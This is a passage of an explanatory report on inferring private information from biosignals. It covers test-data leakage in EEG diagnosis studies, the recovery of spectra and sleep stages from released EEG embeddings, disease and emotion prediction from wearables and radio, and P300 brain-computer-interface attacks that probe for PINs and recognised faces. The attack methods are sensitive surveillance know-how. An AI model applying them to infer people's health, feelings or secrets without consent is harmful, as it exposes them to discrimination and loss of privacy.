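When researchers cut each recording into hundreds of short windows and assign them at random to the training and test data, windows from the same recording can end up in both. A model can then appear to detect a disease when it has only recognised the person, a problem called identity confounding.

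*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a simple example. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres a second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that slow walkers are ill classifies only the fastest and slowest people correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. But if a model trains on nine of ten recordings of each person, it can match each person's speed to their diagnosis, for example by learning that the one who walks at 0.4 metres a second is healthy. It will then score 100% on the remaining recordings, but it will be useless for diagnosing a fifth person.

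EEG is especially prone to this error because people's recordings are distinctive. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, followed 15 people through four sessions over 199 days. The strength of their brain rhythms varied much more between people than between sessions. In a separate dataset of 63 people, splitting the recordings by window inflated the apparent accuracy of diagnosing depression. *LEAD* (2025), which presents a foundation model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from EEG, notes that the risk is greatest when all of a person's windows have the same label, as they do for a long-term illness.

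Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, measured the effect in two public datasets, one of children with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and the other of adults with and without Parkinson's disease. Aggul tested the same type of model with the same features on randomly assigned windows and on people it had not trained on. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, made a similar comparison in a study that trained more than 100,000 neural networks. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each group so that a model gains nothing by always choosing the larger group.

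| Study and task | People | Same people in training and test | New people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggul, ADHD | 121 | 96% | 61% | 50% |
| Aggul, Parkinson's | 149 | 92% | 56% | 50% |
| Del Pup and colleagues, Parkinson's, smallest network | 81 | Nearly 100% | 85% | 50% |
| Del Pup and colleagues, Parkinson's, a deeper network | 81 | Nearly 100% | 53% | 50% |
| Del Pup and colleagues, Alzheimer's, another dementia or healthy, smallest network | 88 | Nearly 100% | 58% | 33% |

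Part of the fall in Aggul's figures comes from an extra flaw in the easy test. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half, so a test window could share half its signal with a training window. Del Pup and colleagues used windows that didn't overlap and still found a large drop. Their 85% is probably still a little high, because they stopped training each network when it did best on the same people they used to test it. When they used a third group of people to decide when to stop, accuracy usually fell further.

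They also trained networks to recognise which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. The drop was much smaller on this task, because everybody had moved both fists, so knowing who the person was didn't reveal which fist it was.

EEG carries some information about ADHD and Parkinson's. Aggul's best neural networks reached 73% for ADHD and 64% for Parkinson's on new people. The 95% confidence interval for the best Parkinson's model was wide, about 55% to 72%. The dataset contained 17,056 windows, but additional windows from the same person don't show how well the model works on other people.

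Many published studies didn't guard against the problem. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, examined 63 studies, and according to Del Pup and colleagues only 27% clearly avoided it. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* proposes testing for the problem by shuffling the diagnoses between people while keeping all of each person's recordings under the same label. The shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, so a model that still does better than chance must be recognising individuals.

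The flaw in the test can, however, become a privacy attack. If a person's old clinic recording is in the training data with its diagnosis, and the model later receives a new recording from the same person, it can reveal the diagnosis just by recognising them, without having learned anything about the disease. This attack only affects people whose diagnosis is already on file somewhere, while a detector that works on new people could expose anybody.

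### Traits left in login features and embeddings

A company may try to protect its users by storing only part of the signal. About a decade ago, Abdul Serwadda and Richard Matovu of Texas Tech University tested whether this removes sensitive information. IEEE Spectrum reported that they extracted the EEG features used by two published login systems from an older medical dataset of people with and without alcoholism. A classifier given only these features identified 25% of the people with alcoholism.

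The 25% figure means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that flagged a quarter of people at random would also catch about 25% of those with alcoholism. But Serwadda and Matovu found that accepting slightly lower login accuracy made alcoholism harder to detect, which suggests that some of the same features were useful for both login and detecting alcoholism.

Embeddings raise the same question today, because a service might share or store them on the assumption that they are safer than raw EEG. In June 2026 Jianwei Tai of Anhui University tested this in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, using three pretrained EEG foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, that were left unchanged, or "frozen". Tai assumed that a service releases the embeddings but withholds the raw EEG. The attacker runs other EEG recordings through the same model and trains a decoder to recover properties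 of the signal from the embeddings.

The main target was the spectrum, the signal's strength at each frequency. Tai scored the decoder by how well its estimates correlated with the real spectrum, then subtracted the best score a decoder could get from random or shuffled embeddings. A result of 0 therefore means no leak, and 1 would mean perfect recovery. The strongest decoder scored 0.38 to 0.75 on new windows from people in the training data. On people it had never trained on, it scored 0.28 to 0.45 across eight combinations of model and recordings, and was clearly above zero in all of them.

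Tai also tried to infer sleep stages, which are easier to understand than a spectrum. A simple classifier trained on the LaBraM embeddings of eight sleepers identified the correct stage for 70% of windows from five others, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common stage. Its balanced accuracy over the five stages was 51%, compared with 20% for guessing. When it only had to tell sleep from waking, balanced accuracy was about 91%.

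After Tai fitted a linear conversion between the foundation models' embeddings, a decoder trained on one model also worked on the others. An attacker could therefore reuse a decoder, but fitting the conversion requires running the same recordings through both models.

Checking only for other kinds of leak would have made these releases look safer than they were. Membership inference was fairly weak, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70. Adding strong noise to the embeddings made them much harder to link to an enrolled person, but left much of the spectral information in place. Tai also tried training the sleep classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. This had almost no effect at settings that kept the classifier useful. That is unsurprising, because a useful sleep-stage classifier has to reveal sleep stages, and differential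 privacy protects the people in the training data and was not designed to hide what a released embedding contains about somebody else.

Tai does not claim that an attacker could recover the original waveform, diagnose an illness, carry out the attack in real time or identify people who are missing from the attacker's reference set. The paper also makes no claim about the general population, since each test used 10 to 23 people. The experiment did not test age or sex, and sleep stage is not a lasting trait. It therefore shows that embeddings keep the kind of information that EEG studies of illness rely on, but not that anyone can infer an illness from them. Doing so may not be hard, since developers build foundation models such as LEAD so that a small classifier can detect illnesses from their embeddings.

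### Parkinson's disease from a watch or a radio

The best evidence that ordinary wearables can reveal a hidden illness comes from UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 British volunteers. Between 2013 and 2015, about 100,000 of them wore a wrist accelerometer for a week. Researchers can link these recordings to diagnoses the volunteers received years later.

*Detecting Parkinson's Disease from Wrist-Worn Accelerometry in the U.K. Biobank* (Williamson, Telfer and colleagues, 2021) compared people who had the disease with healthy people of the same age. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.69 with data from walking, 0.84 with data from periods with little movement and 0.85 with both. Data recorded while someone is moving little may therefore reveal more about the disease than data recorded while they are walking.

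Parkinson's disease is harder to detect before diagnosis. In *Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (2023), Schalkamp and colleagues used the same recordings to distinguish 113 people who were diagnosed up to seven years later from about 33,000 others. Accelerometer data predicted the disease better than genes, lifestyle, blood tests or reported symptoms, but the average precision was 0.07. This means that roughly 7% of the people the model flagged went on to develop the disease, compared with about 0.3% if people were flagged at random.

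Later studies have more cases. *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis* (2026) extracted walking data from the recordings of 73,413 people, 314 of whom developed the disease by September 2023. *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable and portable devices in prodromal Parkinson's disease*, a review published in October 2026, lists another UK Biobank study with 383 people who were diagnosed more than two years after wearing the sensor. These case counts are large for the field but still only in the hundreds, and all the volunteers wore the same research device.

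Breathing during sleep can also reveal Parkinson's disease. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson's disease using nocturnal breathing signals* (2022), Yang and colleagues used overnight breathing data from 7,671 people to train and test a neural network. Its AUC was 0.90 on people held back from training and 0.85 on people from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Most participants wore a breathing belt, but some wore nothing and were measured by a radio device in the bedroom that detected chest movement.

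### Many conditions from one night

Building a separate detector for each disease takes time, which limits how many illnesses anyone will look for. Foundation models remove much of this work. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa et al., 2026) describes SleepFM, a model trained on more than 585,000 hours of sleep laboratory recordings from about 65,000 people, which included brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals.

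The researchers linked the recordings to medical records and tested whether one night's recording could predict later illness. For 130 conditions, the model reached a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index is the probability that, of two people, the one who falls ill first received the higher risk score, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's C-index was 0.85 for dementia and 0.81 for heart attack.

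These scores show that the model ranks people well by risk, but not that it can predict what will happen to a particular person. Age alone predicts dementia and heart disease fairly well, so some of the model's accuracy may come from estimating age from the recording. The results may not hold for the general public, because many of the people studied had a reason to visit a sleep laboratory. They may also be worse with a headband or watch, which records far fewer signals. The method would still worry a privacy regulator more than a detector for one disease would, because adding another condition mainly requires a new set of labels.

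### Age and sex

Age and sex are easier to infer than most illnesses. Every person has both, so researchers have plenty of labelled examples, and both affect the whole body. With age, arteries stiffen, which changes the shape of the pulse, and alpha waves slow down.

In *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2024), Abbaspourazad and colleagues at Apple trained models on recordings from about 141,000 Apple Watch wearers in a research study. In people held out of training, a simple classifier using embeddings of the optical pulse signal distinguished men from women with an AUC of about 0.99, and another model estimated age with an average error of about three years. EEG predicts sex less accurately, with 81% accuracy in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (2018) by van Putten and colleagues.

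An estimated age can also be used to infer health. The Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry describes a model, EphysAGE, that learns how EEG normally changes with age and then measures the gap between a person's estimated and actual age, to study how the brain ages in people with psychiatric illnesses. A 45-year-old consumer who sees a "brain age" of 60 may take it as a diagnosis, but tiredness or a badly fitted headband could also cause the gap.

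Someone trying to identify the person behind an unnamed recording can also use these estimates to narrow the search, even if the recording came with no demographic information.

### Why most positive results can be wrong

Nearly all the studies of illness in the Fraunhofer review compared about equal numbers of ill and healthy people. Most illnesses are much rarer in the population, so the same detector produces many more false alarms there for each case it finds.

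Suppose a company runs a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a million wearers, of whom 1% have the illness.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Cleared | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,000 flagged people are ill, or about 8%. In general, the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

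which here is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099). For half of the positive results to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

Few of the detectors described here come close to that on new people. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.4% of people have a depressive disorder. If a detector really had the review's average accuracy for resting EEG, 85.7%, for both ill and healthy people, about 22% of its positive results for depression would be right. The reviewers add that real patients often have several disorders at once, and that most of the studies matched their groups by age, which someone analysing a random recording can't do. They conclude that detecting disorders "blindly" from public EEG data is not easily possible at the moment.

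Testing people again can help. If the errors on two nights were independent, a second positive result would raise the chance of illness in the example from 8% to 45%. But the errors usually won't be independent, because a healthy person with an unusually stiff walk or weak alpha waves will probably set off the detector every night.

### Why a weak inference can still do harm

A weak detector can be useful in medicine because a doctor who sees a positive result can order a better test, and most of the 99,000 healthy people would then learn that they are well. An advertiser, insurer or employer has little reason to pay for the better test and may act on the flag alone, so many of the people harmed would be healthy. No medical test could correct a wrong flag for a trait such as homosexuality, and in a country that punishes homosexuality, a wrong flag could be as dangerous as a correct one.

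Someone who only cares about averages can also profit from a detector that is usually wrong about the people it flags. In the example, illness is about 74 times as common among flagged people as among those it doesn't flag. An insurer could charge the flagged group more, or an advertiser could sell it a dubious remedy, without knowing which members were ill.

The 9,000 correct flags matter too, because some of those people would have kept the illness private and others wouldn't know they had it. A company could also raise the threshold for flagging someone. It would then miss most ill people, but a larger share of its flags would be correct. If the detector caught a quarter of ill people and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy ones, about 20% of its flags would be correct, and it would still find 2,500 ill people among the million wearers.

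Running the detector takes very little compute once the recordings exist, and a company that keeps old recordings can run a better detector on them later. People who wore a device when no model could detect their illness would have no way of knowing that one now could.

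## Inferring emotion and stress

No outside test can establish whether someone felt sad at 3 p.m., whereas researchers can check an illness detector against a doctor's diagnosis. Researchers who build emotion detectors therefore have to choose what counts as the right answer, and the meaning of a detector's score depends heavily on that choice.

### What the labels stand for

Some researchers label a recording with the emotion they expected a film clip to evoke, while others ask participants to rate their own feelings. Stress researchers often give people an unpleasant task and label everything recorded during it as stress. These methods can give the same recording different labels. If a woman finds a comedy clip dull, her recording counts as positive based on the clip but perhaps as negative based on her rating. A man who enjoys public speaking still counts as stressed if the task was to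 give a speech.

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 public datasets of pulse and skin conductance. Ten take their labels from self-ratings, eight from the stimulus or task, and one from expert judgements. Ratings often use two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to worked up. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger involves more arousal.

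Three datasets dominate the field. In SEED, 15 people watched the same 15 film clips in each of three sessions, and each recording takes its label of positive, neutral or negative from the clip. In DEAP, 32 people watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated each from 1 to 9, and researchers commonly split the ratings at 5 into "high" and "low". Both contain EEG. WESAD contains wearable data from 15 people during a neutral period, funny clips, meditation and a stress test with public speaking and mental arithmetic. Lange and colleagues used WESAD to re-identify people from smartwatch data.

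*LibEMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical EEG pipeline. After the usual cleaning, the software cuts the signal into windows of one to four seconds and calculates the differential entropy of each electrode's signal in five frequency bands. For a signal that follows a bell curve with variance σ², this is ½ log(2πeσ²), essentially the logarithm of the band's power. SEED's 62 electrodes give 310 numbers per window, which a classifier maps to an emotion.

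### The same person and a new person

Liu and colleagues tested ten published methods on SEED and DEAP under the same rules, using EEG and either eye movements or other body signals. Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, trained one type of network on WESAD's chest recordings to distinguish neutral, stressed and amused periods. The table gives the best accuracy for SEED and DEAP, and the results from two of the WESAD sensors.

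| Task | Same person in training and test | New people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED, three emotions | 82% | 57% | 33% |
| DEAP, high or low valence | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| DEAP, high or low arousal | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| WESAD, three states, from ECG | 99.9% | 83% | 33% |
| WESAD, three states, from skin temperature | 99.9% | 55% | 33% |

Some results on new people are even weaker than they look. The F1 score falls when a model neglects one of the possible answers. The best method for new people in DEAP had an F1 score of about 36% for valence, almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. The skin-temperature model for WESAD correctly identified only 34% of the examples of each state on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Its 55% accuracy probably comes from choosing "neutral" most of the time, since the neutral period is the longest.

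Differences between people's bodies explain part of the gap between the columns. A pulse of 80 might mean stress in someone whose resting pulse is 55 but be normal for someone whose resting pulse is 78. A model given a person's calm recordings can adjust for this.

But the WESAD figures could also come from the model learning features of each recording session rather than of the person. Each person was recorded in only one session, and the windows were one second long, about the length of a heartbeat. It is hard to believe that one heartbeat reveals stress 99.9% of the time. A single accelerometer axis also scored above 99.7%, perhaps because people sat or moved differently during each task. Oliver and Dakshit acknowledge that their test can't separate what the model learned about a person from what it learned about that session.

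In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) studied intense emotion in conditions closer to ordinary life. People wore a Samsung smartwatch for four weeks, and a phone app occasionally asked whether they had felt an intense emotion some minutes earlier. The researchers pretrained a network on 2.2 million ten-second stretches of pulse data from 22 people. It transferred well to recognising physical activity in new people. For intense emotion, they tested it on 3,066 answers from 24 other people, and it did no better than naive baselines when it had no data from the person being tested. Giving it the person's own first days of labelled data helped more than pretraining did.

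Singh and colleagues report more encouraging results. Models trained on one kind of dataset reached F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.81 on another, for example from daily-life data to laboratory data. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 65% of recordings are "high arousal", a model that always predicts "high" gets an F1 of 0.79 for that class.

### Learning the film clip, or nothing at all

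Many papers report much better results for new people than Liu and colleagues found. *SDC-Net* (2025), for example, reached 91.85% on SEED. One reason is that, as Liu and colleagues noticed, most studies keep whichever version of their model scores best on the test data. One method had a published accuracy of 94.58% on SEED when trained and tested on the same person. Liu and colleagues got 86.50% when they repeated the original set-up, and 71.88% when they chose the model using separate data.

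Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, reviewed 101 papers that used DEAP and found at least one of four such errors in about 87% of them. The most common was window leakage, also found in studies of illness, in which pieces of the same trial appear in both the training and the test data. When they classified valence in DEAP with whole trials held out, accuracy stayed near 52%. When they mixed pieces of the same trial across the training and test data, accuracy rose above 90% with six pieces per trial and to nearly 100% with 60.

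The researchers then put a 64-channel EEG cap on a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour and gave the trials random labels. Mixing the pieces inflated accuracy for the watermelon too. When they tuned the classifier's settings on the test data, its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 77.6%.

Testing a model on new people can still mislead if they watch the same clips as the people it was trained on. In SEED, the label depends only on the clip, so a model can predict the label by recognising the clip, perhaps from the brain's response to its cuts and sounds, without detecting emotion. This is similar to the identity confounding that inflates the measured accuracy of illness detectors when they recognise individual patients.

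Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested this on three published methods. Using the embeddings, a simple classifier identified which of SEED's 15 clips a new person was watching with 40% to 44% accuracy. Chance is 6.7%, and predicting the clip from the emotion alone would be at most 20% accurate, because there are five clips for each emotion.

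The researchers then held out clips as well as people. The results below are for telling positive from negative clips in FACED, a dataset of 123 people. For the last column, they shuffled the training labels so that the model had nothing to learn.

| Method | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
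| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The shuffled models beat 50% because each method picks its best version on the test data. Two of the three methods therefore did about as well on new clips as if they had learned nothing. MSHCL kept most of its accuracy, so the EEG does seem to carry information beyond the clip's identity. After correcting for the shuffled result, Xu and Plataniotis found losses of 2 to 44 points across their datasets, and about 12 points on SEED. They consider these lower bounds because the networks that produced the embeddings had already trained on every clip.

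### Emotion from radio reflections

*Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (Zhao, Adib and Katabi, 2016) describes EQ-Radio, a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that infers emotions without any sensor on the body. A low-power radio transmits a signal that sweeps from 5.46 to 7.25 GHz every four milliseconds and separates the reflections by distance, which isolates the person from the furniture. As in Wi-Fi sensing, small chest movements shift the phase of the reflected wave, φ = 2π*d*/λ, where *d* is the path length and λ is the wavelength.

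Breathing moves the chest far more than the heartbeat does, but more slowly. The researchers therefore used acceleration instead of distance, which makes heartbeats stand out. For movements of equal size, one that repeats five times as often has 25 times the acceleration.

The researchers still had to find where each beat began. An ECG has a sharp spike in each beat, but the shape of a reflected heartbeat depends on the person's body and posture. Their algorithm roughly divides the signal into beats and averages them to get a typical shape. It then divides the signal again to match that shape better, allowing beats to stretch or shrink, and repeats both steps until the result settles. Across 30 people and more than 130,000 beats, the average error in the length of a beat was 3.2 milliseconds. The emotion classifier relies on tiny variations between beats, and errors of 40 to 50 milliseconds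 reduced its accuracy to 44%.

For the emotion test, 12 people, six of them with acting experience, sat alone and used memories, music or videos to evoke joy, pleasure, sadness or anger. Afterwards, they reported when they had felt the emotion. The system identified the emotion 87% of the time when it was trained on data from the same person and 72.3% of the time when it was not, compared with 25% for random guessing. An ECG monitor was only slightly more accurate, at 88.2% and 73.2%.

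The result for new people is good, and the labels came from the participants' own reports. But the participants, half of whom had acting experience, deliberately summoned strong emotions while sitting still, which made their emotions easier to detect than mild annoyance during dinner, for example. According to Robohub's *EQ-Radio*, Dina Katabi planned to add emotion detection to a fall detector for older people made by her company, Emerald.

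Later studies report higher scores with weaker tests. *Remote Emotion Recognition Using Continuous-Wave Bio-Radar System* (Gouveia, Soares and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 99.7% with 20 people who watched comedy, scary videos or documentaries half a metre from a radar. Each kind was shown on a different day, so the model could have learned how someone was sitting or breathing that day. The radar can work without people being aware of it, which the paper presents as an advantage because their reactions would be more authentic, but this is also the main reason to worry about the technique.

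*High-Fidelity Emotion Recognition via SDR-Based Wireless Sensing and Deep Learning* (2025) reports accuracies above 99.6% from channel state information. Scores like these mean little unless the system is tested on new people and on new days. Better data may be coming. Biometric Update's *Researchers claim mmWave biometrics enable privacy-preserving emotion recognition dataset* describes radar recordings of 15 people, paired with the participants' own ratings. In *RF-Behavior*, Zuo, Song and colleagues (2025) combine radar with radio tags, cameras and motion sensors.

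### Why arousal does not settle the emotion

Some psychologists think that better data won't solve the problem, because the body has no fixed signature for each emotion. They argue that the same emotion can affect people differently, so one angry person shouts with a racing heart while another goes quiet and still. Different emotions can also produce the same bodily state. A racing heart may accompany fear or delight, or come from climbing stairs. Since a sensor on the body records only the bodily state, they conclude that the recording alone cannot establish which emotion the person feels.

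Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known proponent of this view. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, which Barrett co-wrote, uses the name "fingerprints hypothesis" for the opposing idea that each emotion has a diagnostic pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, breathing and sweating. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, by Barrett and colleagues, applies the objection to machine learning, where researchers decide on the categories, choose the stimuli that best separate them, and then treat a classifier's success as evidence that the categories exist in the body. The tests by Xu and Plataniotis support this criticism, since much of what the classifiers had learned was the stimuli.

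Defenders of reliable patterns traditionally reply that each emotion has its own pattern, but that people suppress it, cultures have rules about showing it, and laboratories rarely evoke emotions strongly enough. A weaker version of this reply is that each emotion has a typical pattern from which individual cases vary. Singh and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Sylvia Kreibig as evidence that particular emotions go with particular changes in heart-rate variability, skin conductance and breathing.

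Brain imaging has produced a similar dispute. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis by Barrett's side in which every brain area that responded to one basic emotion also responded to at least one other. But *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, which Barrett also co-wrote, found patterns across many brain networks that could predict which emotion a study had targeted. Even if those patterns are real, they come from whole-brain scans, which a watch or headband can't produce.

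The disagreement is mostly about how much the patterns overlap. No detector can work if they overlap completely, but if they overlap partly, a detector can improve on guessing, as EQ-Radio did with new people, though it will often be wrong about a particular moment. The evidence fits partial overlap better. The objection also applies only to the signal by itself. An employer who can match a jump in someone's pulse to a meeting with their manager has much more evidence of what that person felt than the pulse alone provides.

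Commercial stress scores are a good test because millions of people see them. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared the score from a Garmin watch with what Dutch students said they felt. For three months, the students answered four surveys a day that asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch gave a score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. The researchers averaged the scores from the half hour around each survey.

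Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, a one-point rise in self-rated stress went with a rise of about half a point on the watch's 100-point scale. The standardised association was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match, and for many students it was negative. The result hardly changed with other time windows. Sleep measurements agreed much better with the students' reports. According to Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren’t That Good at Measuring Stress*, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, told The Guardian that the correlation for stress was "basically zero". Fried told the newspaper that heart rate "also goes up for sexual arousal or joyful experiences".

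Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) reported that the watch "may often be wrong". That is true if stress means feeling stressed, but the watch may still correctly detect that the body is working harder, and a single survey question is an imperfect measure too. *Assessing stress level scores* (2025) found that Garmin's score only marginally improved predictions of self-reported stress, and that heart rate was more strongly associated with self-reported stress than Garmin's score was.

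### Correct readings, wrong readings and who acts on them

An accurate emotion detector can harm people by revealing feelings they want to hide, such as grief they are keeping from colleagues, fear of a partner or attraction to someone in the room. This harm grows as detectors improve. It is likely to be greatest when an organisation holds a long, labelled history of one person, for example from an app that records their pulse and asks them to keep a mood diary.

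Wrong readings harm people when somebody acts on them. If an employer scores 500 workers for anger once an hour over an eight-hour shift, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of calm readings, the 4,000 daily readings will include about 200 false flags. A wrongly flagged worker has little defence, because their own word is the only evidence of how they felt. More accurate detectors would reduce this harm but reveal more about people's emotions, so a rule that only requires accuracy would not protect their privacy.

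Schools and employers have already tried such monitoring. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that pupils at a Chinese primary school were wearing EEG headbands from the Massachusetts start-up BrainCo that gave teachers an attention score for each child. Local officials halted the trial after public criticism. The South China Morning Post reported in 2018 that workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wore caps with brainwave sensors while software checked the readings for depression, anxiety or rage. The results on new people give little reason to think that a work cap could tell those three apart.

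Mining and haulage companies have used SmartCap, which estimates a driver's drowsiness from EEG electrodes inside a cap. Drowsiness is a more reasonable target than emotion because it changes the EEG in well-known ways and researchers can check whether the driver actually nodded off. The EU makes a similar distinction by banning emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons.

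Research projects also collect such data in these settings. The datasets that Singh and colleagues compared include wristband recordings from 15 people under stress at work in a hospital and from 44 people at a university over 13 weeks. Siepe and colleagues gathered their students' data for a project to warn of depression before it starts. Many students might welcome such a warning from a doctor but not from an admissions office.

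Police have used signs of bodily arousal to detect lying for about a century. The polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating, and an examiner uses these measurements to judge whether a suspect is lying. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that psychological states other than deception can produce the same responses. Police have also tested newer methods that need no contact. The BBC reported in 2021 that a software engineer had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where they analysed the faces of Uyghurs.

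## Inferring intended actions, private knowledge and inner speech

Researchers can check a decoder of intended actions or words more easily than an emotion detector, because they can see which key the person then presses, or they chose the word in advance. The decoder's accuracy depends on how close the thought is to an action and how much the person cooperates.

| What researchers try to decode | Where the best evidence comes from | What the person has to do |
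|---|---|---|
| A movement | Muscle sensors on the wrist | Wear the band and move |
| Recognition of something familiar | EEG | Watch a screen while possible answers flash up |
| Words someone tries to say or type | Implanted electrodes, or a magnetic scanner | Attempt given sentences to train the decoder |
| Words someone only imagines | Implanted electrodes | Have surgery, then imagine given sentences |
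| A meaning, plan or preference | Functional MRI | Lie still in a scanner, often for hours, and pay attention |

### Movements

Wrist muscles are the easiest source to decode. New users of Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband wrote about 21 words a minute, without calibrating it, by moving their fingers as if they held a pen. A wristband can detect an action slightly early, because the electrical signal reaches the muscle a few hundredths of a second before the finger moves. It can also detect movements too small to see. It normally can't detect an action that the wearer only considers, because the brain has not sent the muscles a command.

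As the brain prepares a voluntary movement, a slow voltage called the readiness potential builds up over the top of the head for a second or so beforehand, and EEG can detect it. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2019 EEG study of typing that could track the motor areas for the left and right hands as they switched on and off. A companion study to Meta's found traces of the coming word, syllable and letter before the key press. These signals allow prediction a fraction of a second ahead, when the person is already carrying out the plan.

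### Recognising something familiar

The voltage on the scalp rises briefly about 300 milliseconds after someone sees something that matters to them, such as their own name in a list of names. This response, called the P300, is only a few millionths of a volt, so software has to show each item many times and combine the results.

*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) developed an attack that uses the P300 to infer private information. At the time, the app stores for consumer EEG headsets gave outside developers unrestricted access to the raw signal. The researchers imagined a malicious developer whose game flashes possible answers to a private question and records which one evokes the largest response.

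Twenty-eight computer science students wore an Emotiv headset with 14 electrodes. To calibrate the software, each student counted how often a particular digit appeared on the screen. Pictures or words then flashed for a quarter of a second each, for about 90 seconds per question. The software scored the response to every flash and ranked the items by their total scores.

Its first guess was right for about 20% of students for the first digit of a PIN, compared with 10% by chance, and for almost 60% for the month of birth, compared with 8%. For the student's bank, which it guessed using photographs of cash machines, the paper gives both 20% and almost 30%. The PIN result is weak by itself, because 20% of 28 people is about six, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

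The paper also measures the leak as a reduction in entropy, the attacker's remaining uncertainty. Twelve equally likely months have an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The best classifier reduced this by 43% to about 2.0 bits, as if only four months were left. For most of the other secrets the reduction was 10% to 20%, equivalent to narrowing ten digits to between six and eight. Some of that reduction is due to the small sample, because even random rankings from 28 people are uneven. With ten choices, this alone would produce an apparent reduction of about 7%.

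The students also helped more than a victim would. The screen asked them which month they were born in just before the months appeared, and the experimenter told them they would have to enter the first digit of a random PIN they had memorised for the test. The attack also depended on the choice of pictures, and it failed with bank logos because the students recognised all of them.

In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information* (2013), Frank, Hwu and colleagues pointed out that users would soon notice 90 seconds of flashing pictures, so they hid the pictures in a Charlie Chaplin film. A portrait of Barack Obama or a blurred face appeared in a corner every five seconds for 13.3 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. The classifier guessed correctly for 18 of 27 people, whether or not they had seen anything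 odd, which reduced the attacker's uncertainty by 20.8%.

That experiment used a 64-electrode laboratory cap. Obama's portrait was sharp, appeared less often than the blurred comparison face and was always in the top right corner, while the blurred face rotated through the other three corners. Any of these differences could change the brain's response without the viewer recognising anybody.

In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) tried to identify people's real PINs from brain recordings. Eight people gave the PIN they used most, and the researchers showed it 150 times among five random codes while recording from 32 electrodes. With a model already trained on the same person, identifying the real PIN took 5 to 10 showings of each code for the people whose signals were easiest to read, and 30 to 40 for those whose signals were hardest. Without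 such a model, the attack needed roughly five to ten times as much data. One of the eight gave no usable signal, and a model trained on one person usually failed on another.

Finding an unknown PIN is much harder than choosing among six. Showing all 10,000 four-digit codes ten times each, at one per second, would take 28 hours, and codes such as 0000 look familiar to everyone. The researchers suggest that an attacker could show ten codes to each of 1,000 users and expect to find about one person's PIN.

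Frank and colleagues mention tests for "guilty knowledge" that worked on people who were trying to hide what they knew. But J. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2004 that people could defeat such tests with simple tricks, such as secretly wiggling a toe when an irrelevant item appeared, which made that item meaningful to them too.

Recognition is therefore the secret a consumer headset could most plausibly reveal, but an attacker must first choose what to test for. A headset can't reveal a PIN that never appears on the screen. Finding out whether someone recognises a banned opposition leader is easier, because the attacker has only one face to test. Wearers may also cooperate readily, since players will happily calibrate a headset to make a game work.

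### Words a person tries to say or type

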